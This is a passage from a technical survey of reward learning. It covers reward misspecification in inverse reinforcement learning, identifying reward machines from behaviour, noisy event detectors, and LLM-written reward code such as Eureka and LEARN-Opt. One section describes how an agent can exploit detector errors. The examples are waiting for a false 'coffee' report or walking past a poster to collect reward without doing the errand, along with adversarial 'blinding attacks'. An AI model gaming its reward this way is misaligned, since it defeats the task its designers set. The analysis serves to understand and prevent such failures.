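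Assuming Boltzmann rationality is therefore much safer than assuming optimality for finding the best behaviour. It can still fail with someone who takes a scenic route out of habit, because the action they take most often is not the best one.

None of the three assumptions tolerates a wrong discount factor. The reason involves potential-based shaping. A learner that assumes the discount factor γ₁ cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward plus γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the true discount factor is γ₂, this addition no longer cancels out over time. It has the same effect as an extra reward of

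(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

on every step. Suppose γ₁ exceeds γ₂ by only 0.001, and Φ is 5,000 at the coffee machine and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gets an extra reward of 5 for every visit to the coffee machine, compared with 1 for a delivery. A slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions causes a similar problem.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. If the discount factor or the model of the environment is wrong by any amount, no learner based on these assumptions can guarantee an error below 0.5. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, even a tiny inaccuracy in the observed policy rules out any guarantee below 1. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that typical errors are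 this large.

The worst cases also depend on a very large hypothesis space, so structure can help by restricting it. A learner that considers only rewards of 0 and 1 could never return the reward with Φ = 5,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the space might avoid some of these failures, but only if it still contains the true reward. Structure can therefore protect a learner from wrong assumptions about the demonstrator, but it also increases the risk that the space excludes the true reward.

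These theorems do not cover a missing proposition, because they assume that the true reward depends only on states and actions the learner can observe. In the meeting example, the person most often chooses to deliver in the visible situation, as someone following "always deliver" would, so a Boltzmann model would not protect the learner.

### Do neural rewards avoid the problem?

Defenders of symbolic rewards can reply that neural networks have blind spots too. Skalse and Abate note that most reward learning algorithms fit a Markov reward to their data. Subramani and colleagues cite the neural reward model that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to train a simulated agent to do backflips. That model scores each transition separately, so a network of this kind could not learn the coffee errand from the robot's position alone. An engineer would also struggle to find the problem by inspecting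 the network's weights.

This reply shows that misspecification is not unique to symbolic rewards, but not that symbolic rewards are equally safe. A network trained on camera images might detect a closed door or people around a table, whereas a labelling function that reports only coffee, office and plant removes this information before learning starts. With only five exceptions to learn from, the network might instead rely on an irrelevant detail of the images, but the relevant detail would still be in its input.

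Readability helps people find mistakes in what a rule contains, but it doesn't show them what the rule leaves out. Nothing in "always deliver" suggests that meetings matter, just as nothing in the shorter errand formula suggested that plants did.

### Is code expressive enough?

Another reply is that code can express any computable reward, including one that depends on an unbounded count. Code can also express modal tasks if it receives a model of the environment as input, but Eureka's reward functions do not receive one.

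A program is still limited by its inputs. If no input indicates whether a meeting is on, no program can compute the rule about meetings. If the inputs include a clock, the program might return 0 for deliveries on Mondays at ten. This rule would fit all 100 demonstrations but would fail once the meeting moved to another day.

Some objectives, such as the coin-flip example, can't be expressed by any reward on trajectories, even with complete inputs. Subramani and colleagues give another example, in which the goal is to make a particular trajectory happen with a probability of at least 50%, but a higher probability is no better. A reward that makes the trajectory worth pursuing also makes a probability of 90% better than one of 50%.

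Even if the right program exists, a search may not find it. The search depends on the language model's prior, and a model that has no information about the meetings is unlikely to write a rule about them. Code removes the limits of finite memory, but it does not supply the missing information.

### Can errors show when to enlarge the class?

A third reply is that the hypothesis space can be expanded. If the remaining errors show a pattern, someone can add a proposition and search again. This works well in the meeting example, where the pattern is so unlikely to be chance that it would still stand out after a thousand other tests. Once someone adds *meeting*, the data strongly favour the true rule.

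The meeting's fixed time helps. If the five meetings had been at irregular times, the exceptions would have looked like random mistakes, and a person would have had to ask the demonstrator about them or check them against a calendar.

Passing the tests would not show that the hypothesis space was adequate either. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) notes that one can establish that a model is misspecified but never be sure that it is well specified. If the recordings came from five weeks without meetings, they would contain no exceptions, and "always deliver" would fit them perfectly.

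A search over transition tables can't practically include every plausible proposition from the start, because each one squares the number of possible tables. A designer has to leave most propositions out and rely on errors in the data, or on someone who knows the office, to show which omissions matter.

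## Whether behaviour determines the structure of the reward

Suppose the designer has chosen the right propositions, so that some reward machine over them expresses the true objective. The learner still has to distinguish that machine from others that might explain the behaviour it observes. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour even when their form is fixed, and leaving the form open adds many possible arrangements of memory in the machine.

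*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) proves that a sufficiently complete record of behaviour determines the reward machine, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. Two older results seem to conflict with this, one about demonstrators who plan badly and the other about learners who see only successes.

### What an observer can record

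In Shehab and colleagues' setting, every environment state has exactly one proposition as its label. The agent knows the machine state u and follows a policy π(a | s, u). The observer sees neither u nor the rewards, but can record the label history σ, which determines u. The observer's record is the prefix tree policy,

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(u₀, σ))

where δ*(u₀, σ) is the machine state reached by reading σ from the initial state u₀. It gives the probability of each action in each environment state, after each label history that can lead there. A record of depth l covers histories of up to l labels.

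Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. No observation of behaviour in that environment can distinguish them, so a learner can at best find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Machines are policy-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their states or only on transitions the environment never triggers.

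"Optimal" here means entropy-regularised, as in the maximum-causal-entropy model, where the agent also gets a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ. Its action probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another, whereas a strictly optimal agent's behaviour would show only which action is best.

### Different behaviour in the same place

The proof starts from a lemma. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after histories σ and σ′, the two histories must lead to different machine states, because otherwise the formula above would give the same probabilities. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. The converse is false, since an agent may act identically in two different machine states.

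In the running example, an agent patrols a 4 by 4 grid. It has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order, earns a reward of 1 on reaching D, and then starts again. The true reward machine has four states, one for each room the agent may need to visit next. Here are some histories, with repeated labels left out.

| History | Current room | Room needed next |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| ABA | A | C |
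| ABCBA | A | D |
| AB | B | C |
| ABAB | B | C |
| ABCBAB | B | D |
| ABCDCB | B | A |

Behaviour in room A distinguishes only three of the four machine states, because an agent in room A never needs to visit A next. The same is true of the other rooms, so behaviour in a single room is not enough to show that there are four.

Combining the rooms shows that the machine needs at least four states. If it had only three, the histories A, ABA and ABCBA would occupy all of them, and ABCDC would have to share a state with one of the three. Two histories that share a state still share one after a B is added to each, so ABCDCB would share a state with AB, ABAB or ABCBAB. But the agent heads for A after ABCDCB and not after any of the others, so ABCDCB can't share a state with any of them.

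### Handing the deduction to a solver

A SAT solver can carry out such deductions automatically. Shehab and colleagues use one true-or-false variable for each possible transition, which says whether proposition k moves the machine from state i to state j. The patrol has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them. The variables must satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- **Determinism:** each proposition leads from a given machine state to at most one next state.
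- **Full specification:** it leads to at least one.
- **Negative examples:** the two histories in each pair end in different machine states. The encoding multiplies the transition matrices along each history, and the two results may not mark the same state.
- **Non-stuttering:** a proposition that moves the machine into a state keeps it there if the proposition repeats.

The non-stuttering constraint is optional and suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room. It would exclude JIRP's driving task, where the car had to stop for exactly one time unit. In the patrol task, it let the learner shorten AAABC to ABC, which cut the negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solving time from 7.0 seconds to 0.8.

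Like JIRP, the algorithm adds machine states one at a time until the solver finds a solution. Without negative examples, it would always stop at one state. Once it has the transitions, it uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for each combination of machine state and label.

### How much history is enough

The theorem says that a record of depth

|S| · u_max²

is enough for the algorithm to return a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Here |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states.

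To see why, suppose the true machine and the learned one run side by side as the agent moves. Each step combines an environment state with a state of each machine, so there are at most |S| · u_max² combinations. Suppose also that the learned machine fits the record to this depth but fails on a longer pair of histories, sending both to the same state although the agent acts differently after them.

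A longer history must visit some combination twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits shortens the history without changing where it ends. After enough cuts, both histories are within the recorded depth, the agent still acts differently after them, and the learned machine still sends them to the same state. But such a pair would be among the negative examples, which the learned machine satisfies, so no such longer pair can exist.

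For the patrol, the formula gives 16 × 4² = 256 labels. In practice, far less was enough.

| Task | Depth in the theorem | Depth used | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 256 | 6 | The true one, under 6 namings |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 144 | 9 | The true one, apart from naming |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 540 | 9 | The true one, under 2 namings |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding a third | 960 | 8 | Over 1,000 with four states |

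The hallway adds a label between any two rooms, so the shortest history that reaches the last stage grows from ABC to AHBHC.

In the last task, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after finishing correctly. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and its behaviour is the same after success as after permanent failure. With a limit of three machine states, the solver merged these two outcomes into one state and found only one machine, apart from differences in how its states were named.

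That merged machine can still encourage the right behaviour by giving a higher reward for entering the shared state through success than through failure. But a program could not use the machine's state to report whether the robot had succeeded. The coffee errand has the same problem, since *done* and *failed* both end the episode and no behaviour follows either.

### From exact probabilities to demonstrations

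Shehab and colleagues also estimated action probabilities from finite sets of demonstrations, using confidence bounds to allow for sampling error. A few incorrect negative examples could make the problem unsolvable, so they used a weighted MAX-SAT solver, which can violate some constraints for a penalty.

On the three-arrangement stacking task, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps each left 24 possible machines, and 5,000 left four. Two of the four were the true machine under different names. In the other two, returning to the first arrangement after completing the second sent the machine back a stage. Excluding those two took a million demonstrations.

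On the avoidance task, a thousand demonstrations reduced the possible reward structures to four, but even a million did not settle which was correct. Two of the four did not apply the prohibition after the first stage. Ruling them out would require the agent to build the forbidden arrangement and then return to an earlier one, which rarely happens by chance. The data therefore left part of the prohibition unsettled, and a designer would probably most want to get that part right.

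The paper also applies the method to a simulated robot arm and to recordings of mice in a labyrinth. Dividing the arm's positions and speeds into intervals gave about 17.4 million environment states. Under the theorem, even a three-state machine would then need a depth of about 157 million, but the episodes lasted only 160 steps. For the mice, about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, because the animals had never visited most states or tried most actions. Shehab and colleagues raised these to 0.05 before fitting the reward. Nobody knows the mice's true reward, so the result shows that the method can produce a machine from real data, but not that the machine is correct.

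### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- The learner knows how the environment responds to actions.
- It knows the label of every environment state.
- It knows an upper limit on the number of machine states.
- The demonstrator is optimal in the entropy-regularised sense.
- The learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities accurately to the required depth.

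The lemma requires only that the demonstrator acts the same way whenever the environment state and the machine state are the same. A demonstrator that plans very badly can still satisfy this, so the negative examples reveal memory even if the demonstrator is not optimal. Optimality matters when the algorithm fits the rewards.

The memory may have nothing to do with the goal, however. In the cookie domain, a good agent has to remember where the cookie might be, although a one-state machine computes the reward. In a 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues distinguish memory needed because of incomplete observation from memory needed because of the task's structure, and address only the second. Memory can also reflect habit. If a courier takes the lift and the stairs on alternate trips for no reason, the solver will add a machine state to track the alternation.

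### Learning the labels too

The 2026 method also drops the assumption that the learner knows the labels. It replaces the label history with the sequence of environment states the agent has visited, so the solver must choose both the transitions and a label for every environment state. A depth of |S| · u_max² is still sufficient.

In a simulated warehouse, a robot had to alternate between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. Using a record of depth 9, the solver gave separate labels to the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone, and grouped all other cells together. On the patrol task, it recovered the four rooms and the reward machine, and its 36 solutions differed only in naming.

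The negative examples constrain only which state the machine enters next. If stepping on a plant reduced the reward by one point but left the machine state unchanged, these examples would not distinguish a plant from bare floor. The mistake of treating them the same would have to show up in the reward-fitting step.

The larger difficulty is computational. The number of environment-state histories grows much faster with depth than the number of label histories. On the patrol, there were 6,895 state histories at depth 6 and about 382,000 at depth 9. These produced 414 million negative examples, which took up 24.8 gigabytes, and Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a sample of them.

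They therefore developed a version that asks about selected longer histories. It starts from a shallow record, samples machines that fit it, and then looks for two longer histories that about half of these machines send to the same state and half to different states. If the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories, the machines that send them to the same state must be wrong. If the demonstrator acts the same way, the query excludes nothing, because the demonstrator can act the same way in different states.

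On the patrol, this version started at depth 6 with 1,152 candidates and could query 250 pairs each time it increased the depth. By depth 13, it had reduced the candidates to the true machine and its renamings in 29 of 30 trials, while choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average. The negative examples took up 0.15 gigabytes, and the total time fell from about two hours to one.

In these experiments, a computer supplied exact answers. With a person, someone would have to recreate each history many times and watch what the person did next. Estimating one probability near one half to within 0.05 takes about 385 observations. With two histories per pair, 250 pairs per depth and seven increases in depth, the total would be about 1.3 million observations. Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation and not yet a practical system.

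### Goals and planning errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann question the assumption that demonstrators act optimally. They model a demonstrator as a reward R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R) and accounts for any mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, such as delivering coffee and walking around the plants, and many pairs of planner and reward could have produced it.

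| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses good actions | Positive for deliveries, negative for plants |
| Chooses the worst actions | Negative for deliveries, positive for plants |
| Walks this way whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action that pays most right now | 1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |

Choosing the simplest explanation does little to rule out the pair with zero reward or the pair that rewards whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any such program also yields the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to describe either of the first two pairs, so both are within a fixed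 number of bits of the simplest possible explanation.

The pair that reverses everything is only two minus signs longer. The true explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to separate the person's goals from their mistakes, while the policy combines them. A preference for simplicity may therefore favour an explanation that contains no goals.

The fixed number of bits depends on the programming language, so the true pair may rank first under some language. But someone would have to choose that language, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer it.

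Restricting the reward to small machines narrows the candidates only a little. It rules out a reward for "whatever this person does" if the labels depend only on where the person is. It doesn't rule out the reversed reward, which has the same transitions with opposite signs, or the zero reward. The zero reward needs only one machine state, so any method that picks the smallest machine would choose it.

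Restricting the planner is more effective. Under Shehab and colleagues' model, an agent with zero reward would act at random and one with the reversed reward would seek out plants, which leaves only the sensible explanation. This result depends on assuming that λ is positive. The probability of one action divided by that of another is exp(d/λ), where d is the first action's value minus the second's. If d = 2 and λ = 1, the first action is 7.4 times as likely as the second. The ratio is the same if d = −2 and λ = −1, so no observation could reveal which sign is right.

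Together, the two restrictions also allow a partial test of whether any reward in the class fits the behaviour. In the patrol, the agent can be in 48 combinations of cell and machine state, each with three free action probabilities, so its behaviour is described by 144 numbers, while the reward has at most 16. Most ways of behaving therefore match no reward in the class, and the test would usually detect a demonstrator who makes irregular mistakes.

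Mistakes that look like pursuing a different goal would pass the test. Suppose an anxious person always goes back to check the coffee machine before delivering. A learner that assumes near-optimality could return a reward machine that requires two visits, which would predict the person's behaviour perfectly. So assuming near-optimality answers Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme cases, but it treats systematic errors as part of the reward. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask the person about the second visit, or watch them on a task whose reward is already known and assume that their errors carry over.

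### Learning from successes alone

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) raises a different problem, which exists even if the demonstrator makes no mistakes. A language here is a set of sequences, such as the label sequences that satisfy a specification. The learner sees members of the language one at a time, guesses the language after each, and succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Finite automata and LTL formulas on finite traces each describe such a class.

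Suppose the rule is either "deliver at most n coffees a day", for some unknown n, or "deliver any number". The learner first sees days with one delivery until it guesses "at most one". A learner that never guesses this would fail if it were the rule. The learner then also sees days with two deliveries until it guesses "at most two", and so on. Every day shown is also consistent with "any number", but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that settles on "any number" avoids this, but it fails whenever there is a limit.

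One solution is to make the class finite, for example by limiting the number of machine states or fixing a formula template. The learner can then choose a candidate that accepts all the examples, provided no stricter candidate also accepts them all. Once the examples include every kind of success, only the true language qualifies. Choosing the smallest automaton would not work, because a one-state automaton that accepts everything always fits the examples.

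Probabilities offer another solution. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner with a prior can identify probabilistic grammars from sentences drawn at random from the grammar. The absence of a sentence then counts as evidence. The random-action baseline in the maximum-entropy formula makes the absence of a behaviour count in the same way. Suppose random actions satisfy a strict rule 5% of the time and a looser rule 10% of the time, and anything that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the looser one. If only the looser rule mattered, about half of all successful demonstrations should break the strict one, and the chance of 20 in a row obeying it would be about one in a million.

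This inference fails if the demonstrator has habits. Someone who is free to deliver any number of coffees but always stops at three will appear to have a limit. The prior must also penalise long descriptions, so that a reward for "exactly these demonstrations" becomes less probable with each new demonstration.

Negative examples in Gold's sense are sequences marked as outside the language. A learner given both positive and negative examples can identify any finite automaton in the limit. Observed rewards, failed exercises and answers to membership queries all provide such labels. Shehab and colleagues get their negative examples from action probabilities rather than from histories marked as failures. These probabilities show what the demonstrator tends to avoid as well as what they do.

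### What each assumption buys

| What the learner knows or assumes | What behaviour can identify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, but nothing about the planner | The policy | The goal, including its sign |
| Labels, a size limit and exact action probabilities to sufficient depth | A smallest memory structure that accounts for the behaviour | Whether the memory serves a goal, a habit or missing information |
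| The same, with known dynamics and entropy-regularised optimality | A reward machine that produces the same behaviour in this environment | Distinctions that do not affect behaviour here |
| Only successes, with a finite list of specifications | The true specification, once all kinds of success have appeared | How many demonstrations that will take |
| Only successes, with a prior and a correct model of how they vary | The specifications that are most probable | Whether a regularity is a rule or a habit |

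Even the strongest of these results can depend on the layout of the environment. In a simple patrol task, each room is a single cell, and the agent always starts in A and can only move to the next room or leave for good. Every visit to D then follows visits to A, B and C, so a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for being in D produces exactly the same behaviour as the true four-state machine. In a building where the agent can move freely, the one-state machine would reward it for staying in D.

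## Whether the symbols match the world

Most of the methods so far assume that the labelling function makes no mistakes. In a real office, the labelling function has to determine from camera images whether the robot is at the coffee machine. The objective depends on these labels as much as on the transition table, so a labelling error can reward the robot for the wrong thing even when every row of the table is correct.

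Suppose the detector wrongly reports "coffee" on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false report in a 100-step episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A false report moves the errand's reward machine from u₀ to u₁, and the robot then earns 1 for walking into the office empty-handed. If the detectors for the office and the plants are equally unreliable, the chance of at least one false report rises to 95%.

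Missed detections do less harm than false ones. If the detector overlooks the coffee machine on 1% of steps, the robot can stay for another step and try again. A false detection lasts for the rest of the episode because the reward machine stores it in memory. Automated checks of the transition table can't catch either error, since the table doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy.

### Weighing each report

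In 2024, Parać and colleagues designed Prob-IRM for this problem. It replaces each yes-or-no label with the probability that the event happened, calculated by Bayes' rule from the sensor's error rates and how common the event is.

When an event is rare, even an accurate sensor's reports of it are often false. Suppose that two of the 108 squares in the office grid have a coffee machine, and that the sensor is right 99% of the time on every square. One reading from each square would give an average of 1.98 true reports of coffee and 1.06 false ones, so about 65% of coffee reports would be correct. The office is only one square, so an equally accurate office sensor would be wrong in more than half of its reports of the office.

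ILASP, the rule learner that Prob-IRM uses, needs definite traces. Prob-IRM therefore samples several from each uncertain one, including each proposition at each step with its calculated probability. Identical samples merge and their weights add up. ILASP then looks for the machine that minimises

length of the rules + total weight of the examples it gets wrong

so it can ignore a rare sensor error when explaining it would require extra rules. JIRP's SAT solver has no such option, because it has to fit every counterexample.

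Like RM-VLM, Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each machine state. After one report of coffee, it might assign 65% to u₁ and 35% to u₀. Reward shaping uses the average potential under these probabilities. With the earlier potential of 0.5 for u₁ and γ = 0.9, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.29, instead of the 0.45 it would receive if the coffee were certain.

When only the sensor for a task's first event was noisy, these agents usually did about as well as agents with handwritten machines, with exceptions at the higher noise levels on the harder tasks. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy and a report was right only half the time, training did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at reports that are right about 75% of the time.

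### Keeping old knowledge

The same group's *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extends Prob-IRM to continuous environments by using PPO to train a neural network that takes the environment state and the probabilities of the machine states as input. ILASP learns from ten traces sampled for each uncertain trace.

The new version generates extra traces from the current machine. It lists every path from the initial state to a terminal state, takes every subsequence of each path, and runs each subsequence through the machine to see how it ends. For the coffee errand, "coffee, office" becomes an example of success, while "coffee" or "office" alone becomes an example of an unfinished episode. Without these extra traces, ILASP could dismiss a rare but valid trace as noise. Methods for perfect labels do not need this step, because they must fit every stored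 trace, however rare.

An incorrect reward machine will generate some incorrect examples, but each counts only a quarter as much as a sampled trace. In a test with the noisiest sensors, this step made learning substantially faster.

At the end of each episode, Prob-IRM compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes with the true outcome. It learns a new machine when the average error passes a threshold, which corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of about 55%. It adopts the new machine only if ILASP gives it a better score. The comparison assumes that someone, such as a human supervisor, can always tell whether the episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. The method's tolerance of bad labels therefore depends partly on reliable information about outcomes.

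### Results and breakdowns

The main experiments add noise to the sensor for the first event in each task, or to both the coffee and mail sensors in the second task. They compare Prob-IRM with the older ILASP method, which treats every label as correct, and with a recurrent network that has no reward machine. The last three tasks involve touching moving coloured balls.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Older ILASP method | Recurrent network |
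|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solves it at all noise levels | Much worse with noise | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail in any order, then office | Solves it at all noise levels | Much worse with noise | Fails |
| Places A, B, C and D in order | Worse at the highest noise level | Fails with noise | Fails |
| Red, green, blue | Solves it at all noise levels | Much worse with noise | Learns much more slowly |
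| Red before green, blue at any time | Solves it at all noise levels | Worse with noise | Learns more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Solves it at all noise levels | Fails even without noise | Makes no progress |

Prob-IRM usually matched agents that had a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer to learn. The last row is unfair to the older method, which had solved problems of this kind before. The new training set-up gave the older method many conflicting examples at once, and its solver ran out of time.

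The paper tests sensor confidences of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the probability that a reported event is real. It describes 80% as a 20% error rate, but with two coffee machines on 108 squares, a sensor reaches 80% confidence if it gives a false report on only 0.47% of steps, about half the rate in the opening example. Even at that rate, an untrained agent that wanders for the full 500 steps of an episode would get at least one false report about 90% of the time.

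Longer tasks are harder. With all agents using 80% sensors, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. If sampling keeps each true detection with a probability of 0.8, it keeps all three detections in 51% of samples and all five in 33%, and false detections corrupt some of those samples. ILASP also slows down, taking 27% of the total training time on average on the four-place task at this noise level and 75% in the worst run, compared with under 0.01% on the coffee task.

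The finite weights can also make the learner alternate between machines. In one constructed example, an agent can succeed by visiting either A or B, but an extra edge adds a penalty of 6, while ignoring either kind of success adds about 5. Prob-IRM then switches forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. According to the paper, this is unlikely in practice because each switch needs exponentially more episodes than the last.

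Prob-IRM did better than the correct handwritten machine in the coffee task when all the sensors were noisy. In the handwritten machine, small probabilities of false coffee and office reports added up until the agent's belief indicated that the task was finished, which ended episodes too early. This probability built up more slowly in the learned machine. That improved performance, but it makes the objective harder to read from the machine, because the machine's structure reflects the sensors' faults as well as the task.

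### How an agent can exploit a detector

If the agent's reward depends on the detector, the agent can earn reward from the detector's mistakes. Suppose the robot is standing next to the office, γ is 0.99, and the detector falsely reports coffee on 1% of steps. The robot can wait for a false report and then step inside, which has an expected return of about 0.50. Actually fetching the coffee has a lower return if it takes more than 70 steps.

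Systematic errors are easier to exploit. If a poster of a coffee cup near the office door always triggers the detector, the robot only has to walk past the poster. Training would favour this route whenever it was shorter than the real errand.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, observed related failures. In their experiments, the agent learned from true rewards but had to infer the machine's state from unreliable detectors. They compared three ways of doing this:

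- The naive method accepts the most likely label at each step.
- Independent updating keeps probabilities for the machine states but treats every reading as new evidence, as Prob-IRM does.
- Temporal dependency modelling predicts the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that some readings repeat the same information.

In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it thinks a square has a 30% chance of containing gold. Digging there a second time gives no new information, but independent updating raises its estimated probability of having found gold to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Agents using this method dug repeatedly in the same square, while those using the third method dug in several squares, which improved their chances of finding gold.

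In a driving task, the agent's camera faced forwards, so it could not see the traffic light when it reversed into the junction. With the naive method, the agent often reversed through a red light to save time. In a cleaning task, agents that used independent updating often stayed in the hall without ever looking into the kitchen, while their estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done at the start. If an agent treated ten readings at that probability as independent, its estimate would rise to 98% even though it had learned nothing about the chore.

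These agents earned no true reward for their false beliefs, so the failures are not reward hacking in the strict sense. Prob-IRM's reward does depend on belief, because the agent gains reward when the probability of success rises and loses reward when the probability of failure rises. The 2026 paper shows that if its agent stays at a suspected coffee machine for two more steps, the probability of having coffee climbs from 65% to 96%, though it reports little practical effect in its experiments. The true outcome of each episode can also reveal a false belief in success, but Prob-IRM responds by learning a new machine without changing the detector.

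An attacker could cause such errors deliberately. Nodari (2023) developed "blinding attacks" on trained agents in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, with versions that target particular events or particular edges of the reward machine. According to the 2026 paper, wrong labels can make such agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong objective.

### Variables that exist only in a simulator

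Reward programs also depend on detecting what is happening in the environment. Eureka's rewards and ARM-FM's event functions get exact values from the simulator, but a real robot would have to estimate those values from cameras and other sensors.

If all the training takes place in simulation, the reward program's inputs need not be available on the real robot. After training, the policy can run without the program, as long as the policy's own inputs exist on the robot. A reward-machine policy π(a | s, u) also takes the machine state u as input, so it still needs labels after training. Li and colleagues designed their methods for this situation, with true rewards available during training and only the unreliable detectors afterwards. A reward program also needs its inputs on the real robot if someone continues training there or uses the program to monitor the robot.

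A simulator variable can also be free of noise and still not track what its name describes. Suppose a simulator sets `has_coffee` to `True` when the robot touches the coffee machine, and does not model liquid. The reward program would give 1 for delivering a cup that the robot had carried upside down. Reading the program would not reveal the error, since its only reference to coffee is the variable's name. Prob-IRM's probabilities would not help either, because the variable is never uncertain. To find the error, someone would have to read the simulator's code or watch a real delivery.

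### Learning the propositions

One could instead learn the labelling function from data. The 2026 paper describes a method by Verginis and colleagues that improves its estimate of the labels while it learns the reward machine, and restarts when the estimate has changed too much. The method is difficult to use in continuous environments because it relies on repeated visits to the same states. Parać and colleagues add that it assumes each state always has the same label, so it would fail if the coffee machine moved between episodes.

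Li and colleagues' third method trains a recurrent network to predict the machine's state directly. The method performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four of their environments. But in the three more complex ones, the network learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct machine states, so something must already have detected the events correctly. They also warn that the network may be inaccurate for transitions that are rare in the data. When they used GPT-4o to label images of the driving task without such training, it did nearly as well as a detector trained on true labels. RM-VLM similarly relies on a vision-language model.

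All these approaches need some other source of information, such as true labels, known outcomes or a language model's general knowledge. Suppose a robot learns its "coffee" detector by seeing which deliveries earned a reward, and every coffee machine in the training building stands next to a blue bin. A detector for blue bins would fit the data perfectly but fail in a building with blue bins elsewhere, as a badly written detector might.

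Learning the detectors makes some errors easier to correct, because a detector whose output conflicts with the recorded rewards can be retrained. It also makes the reward machine harder to read. When a person defines a proposition called *coffee*, readers at least know what the detector is supposed to find. A learned proposition has no name until someone looks at examples that trigger it, and in the training building those examples would all show a coffee machine.

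## Whether scores, diagnostics and readers catch wrong reward code

A reward program can reward the wrong behaviour even when every label it receives is accurate. People can look for such mistakes by scoring the trained agent, watching for warning signs during training, or reading the code. Each check depends on an idea of what the agent should do, and if that idea is incomplete, the check can miss the same thing the reward program does.

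### A score needs a goal

Eureka depends on a human-written fitness function to define the goal. If that function measures only the share of coffee errands that end in a delivery, a reward that sends the robot across the plants can get a perfect score.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call this Eureka's key limitation. In their method, LEARN-Opt, the user supplies only a plain-language description of the system and the objective, and the language model writes the score as well as the reward.

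1. The language model writes eight reward functions. LEARN-Opt trains an agent with each and records what the agents observe and do.
2. The model proposes a way to measure success from these records, then writes code that computes the measure and ranks the candidates. This code is called an analyser. The model writes three of them.
3. Each analyser picks its favourite candidate, and the majority wins.
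4. The model writes eight variations of the winner, and the same analysers judge them. This continues for five rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They then trained new agents with each final reward on four random seeds that the search had not used. The table shows each method's best and average runs.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, best | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, best | LEARN-Opt, average |
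|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid, speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |

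LEARN-Opt's best run beats Eureka's on three tasks, but Eureka's average run is better on three. Both methods' average runs do worse than the default reward on every task, so Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running the search several times and keeping the best result. But they picked the best runs using the human-written measures in the table, which LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary. A user without such a measure would have to choose among the ten runs in some other way.

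Cardenoso and Caarls also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that uses the human-written measures during the search. Its average run reached a speed of 7.01 on the Ant task, up from 5.30, and reduced the quadcopter's distance from 0.75 to 0.46. It did slightly better on two other tasks and worse on Cartpole. The model's own scores were therefore usable but usually less helpful than the human-written measures.

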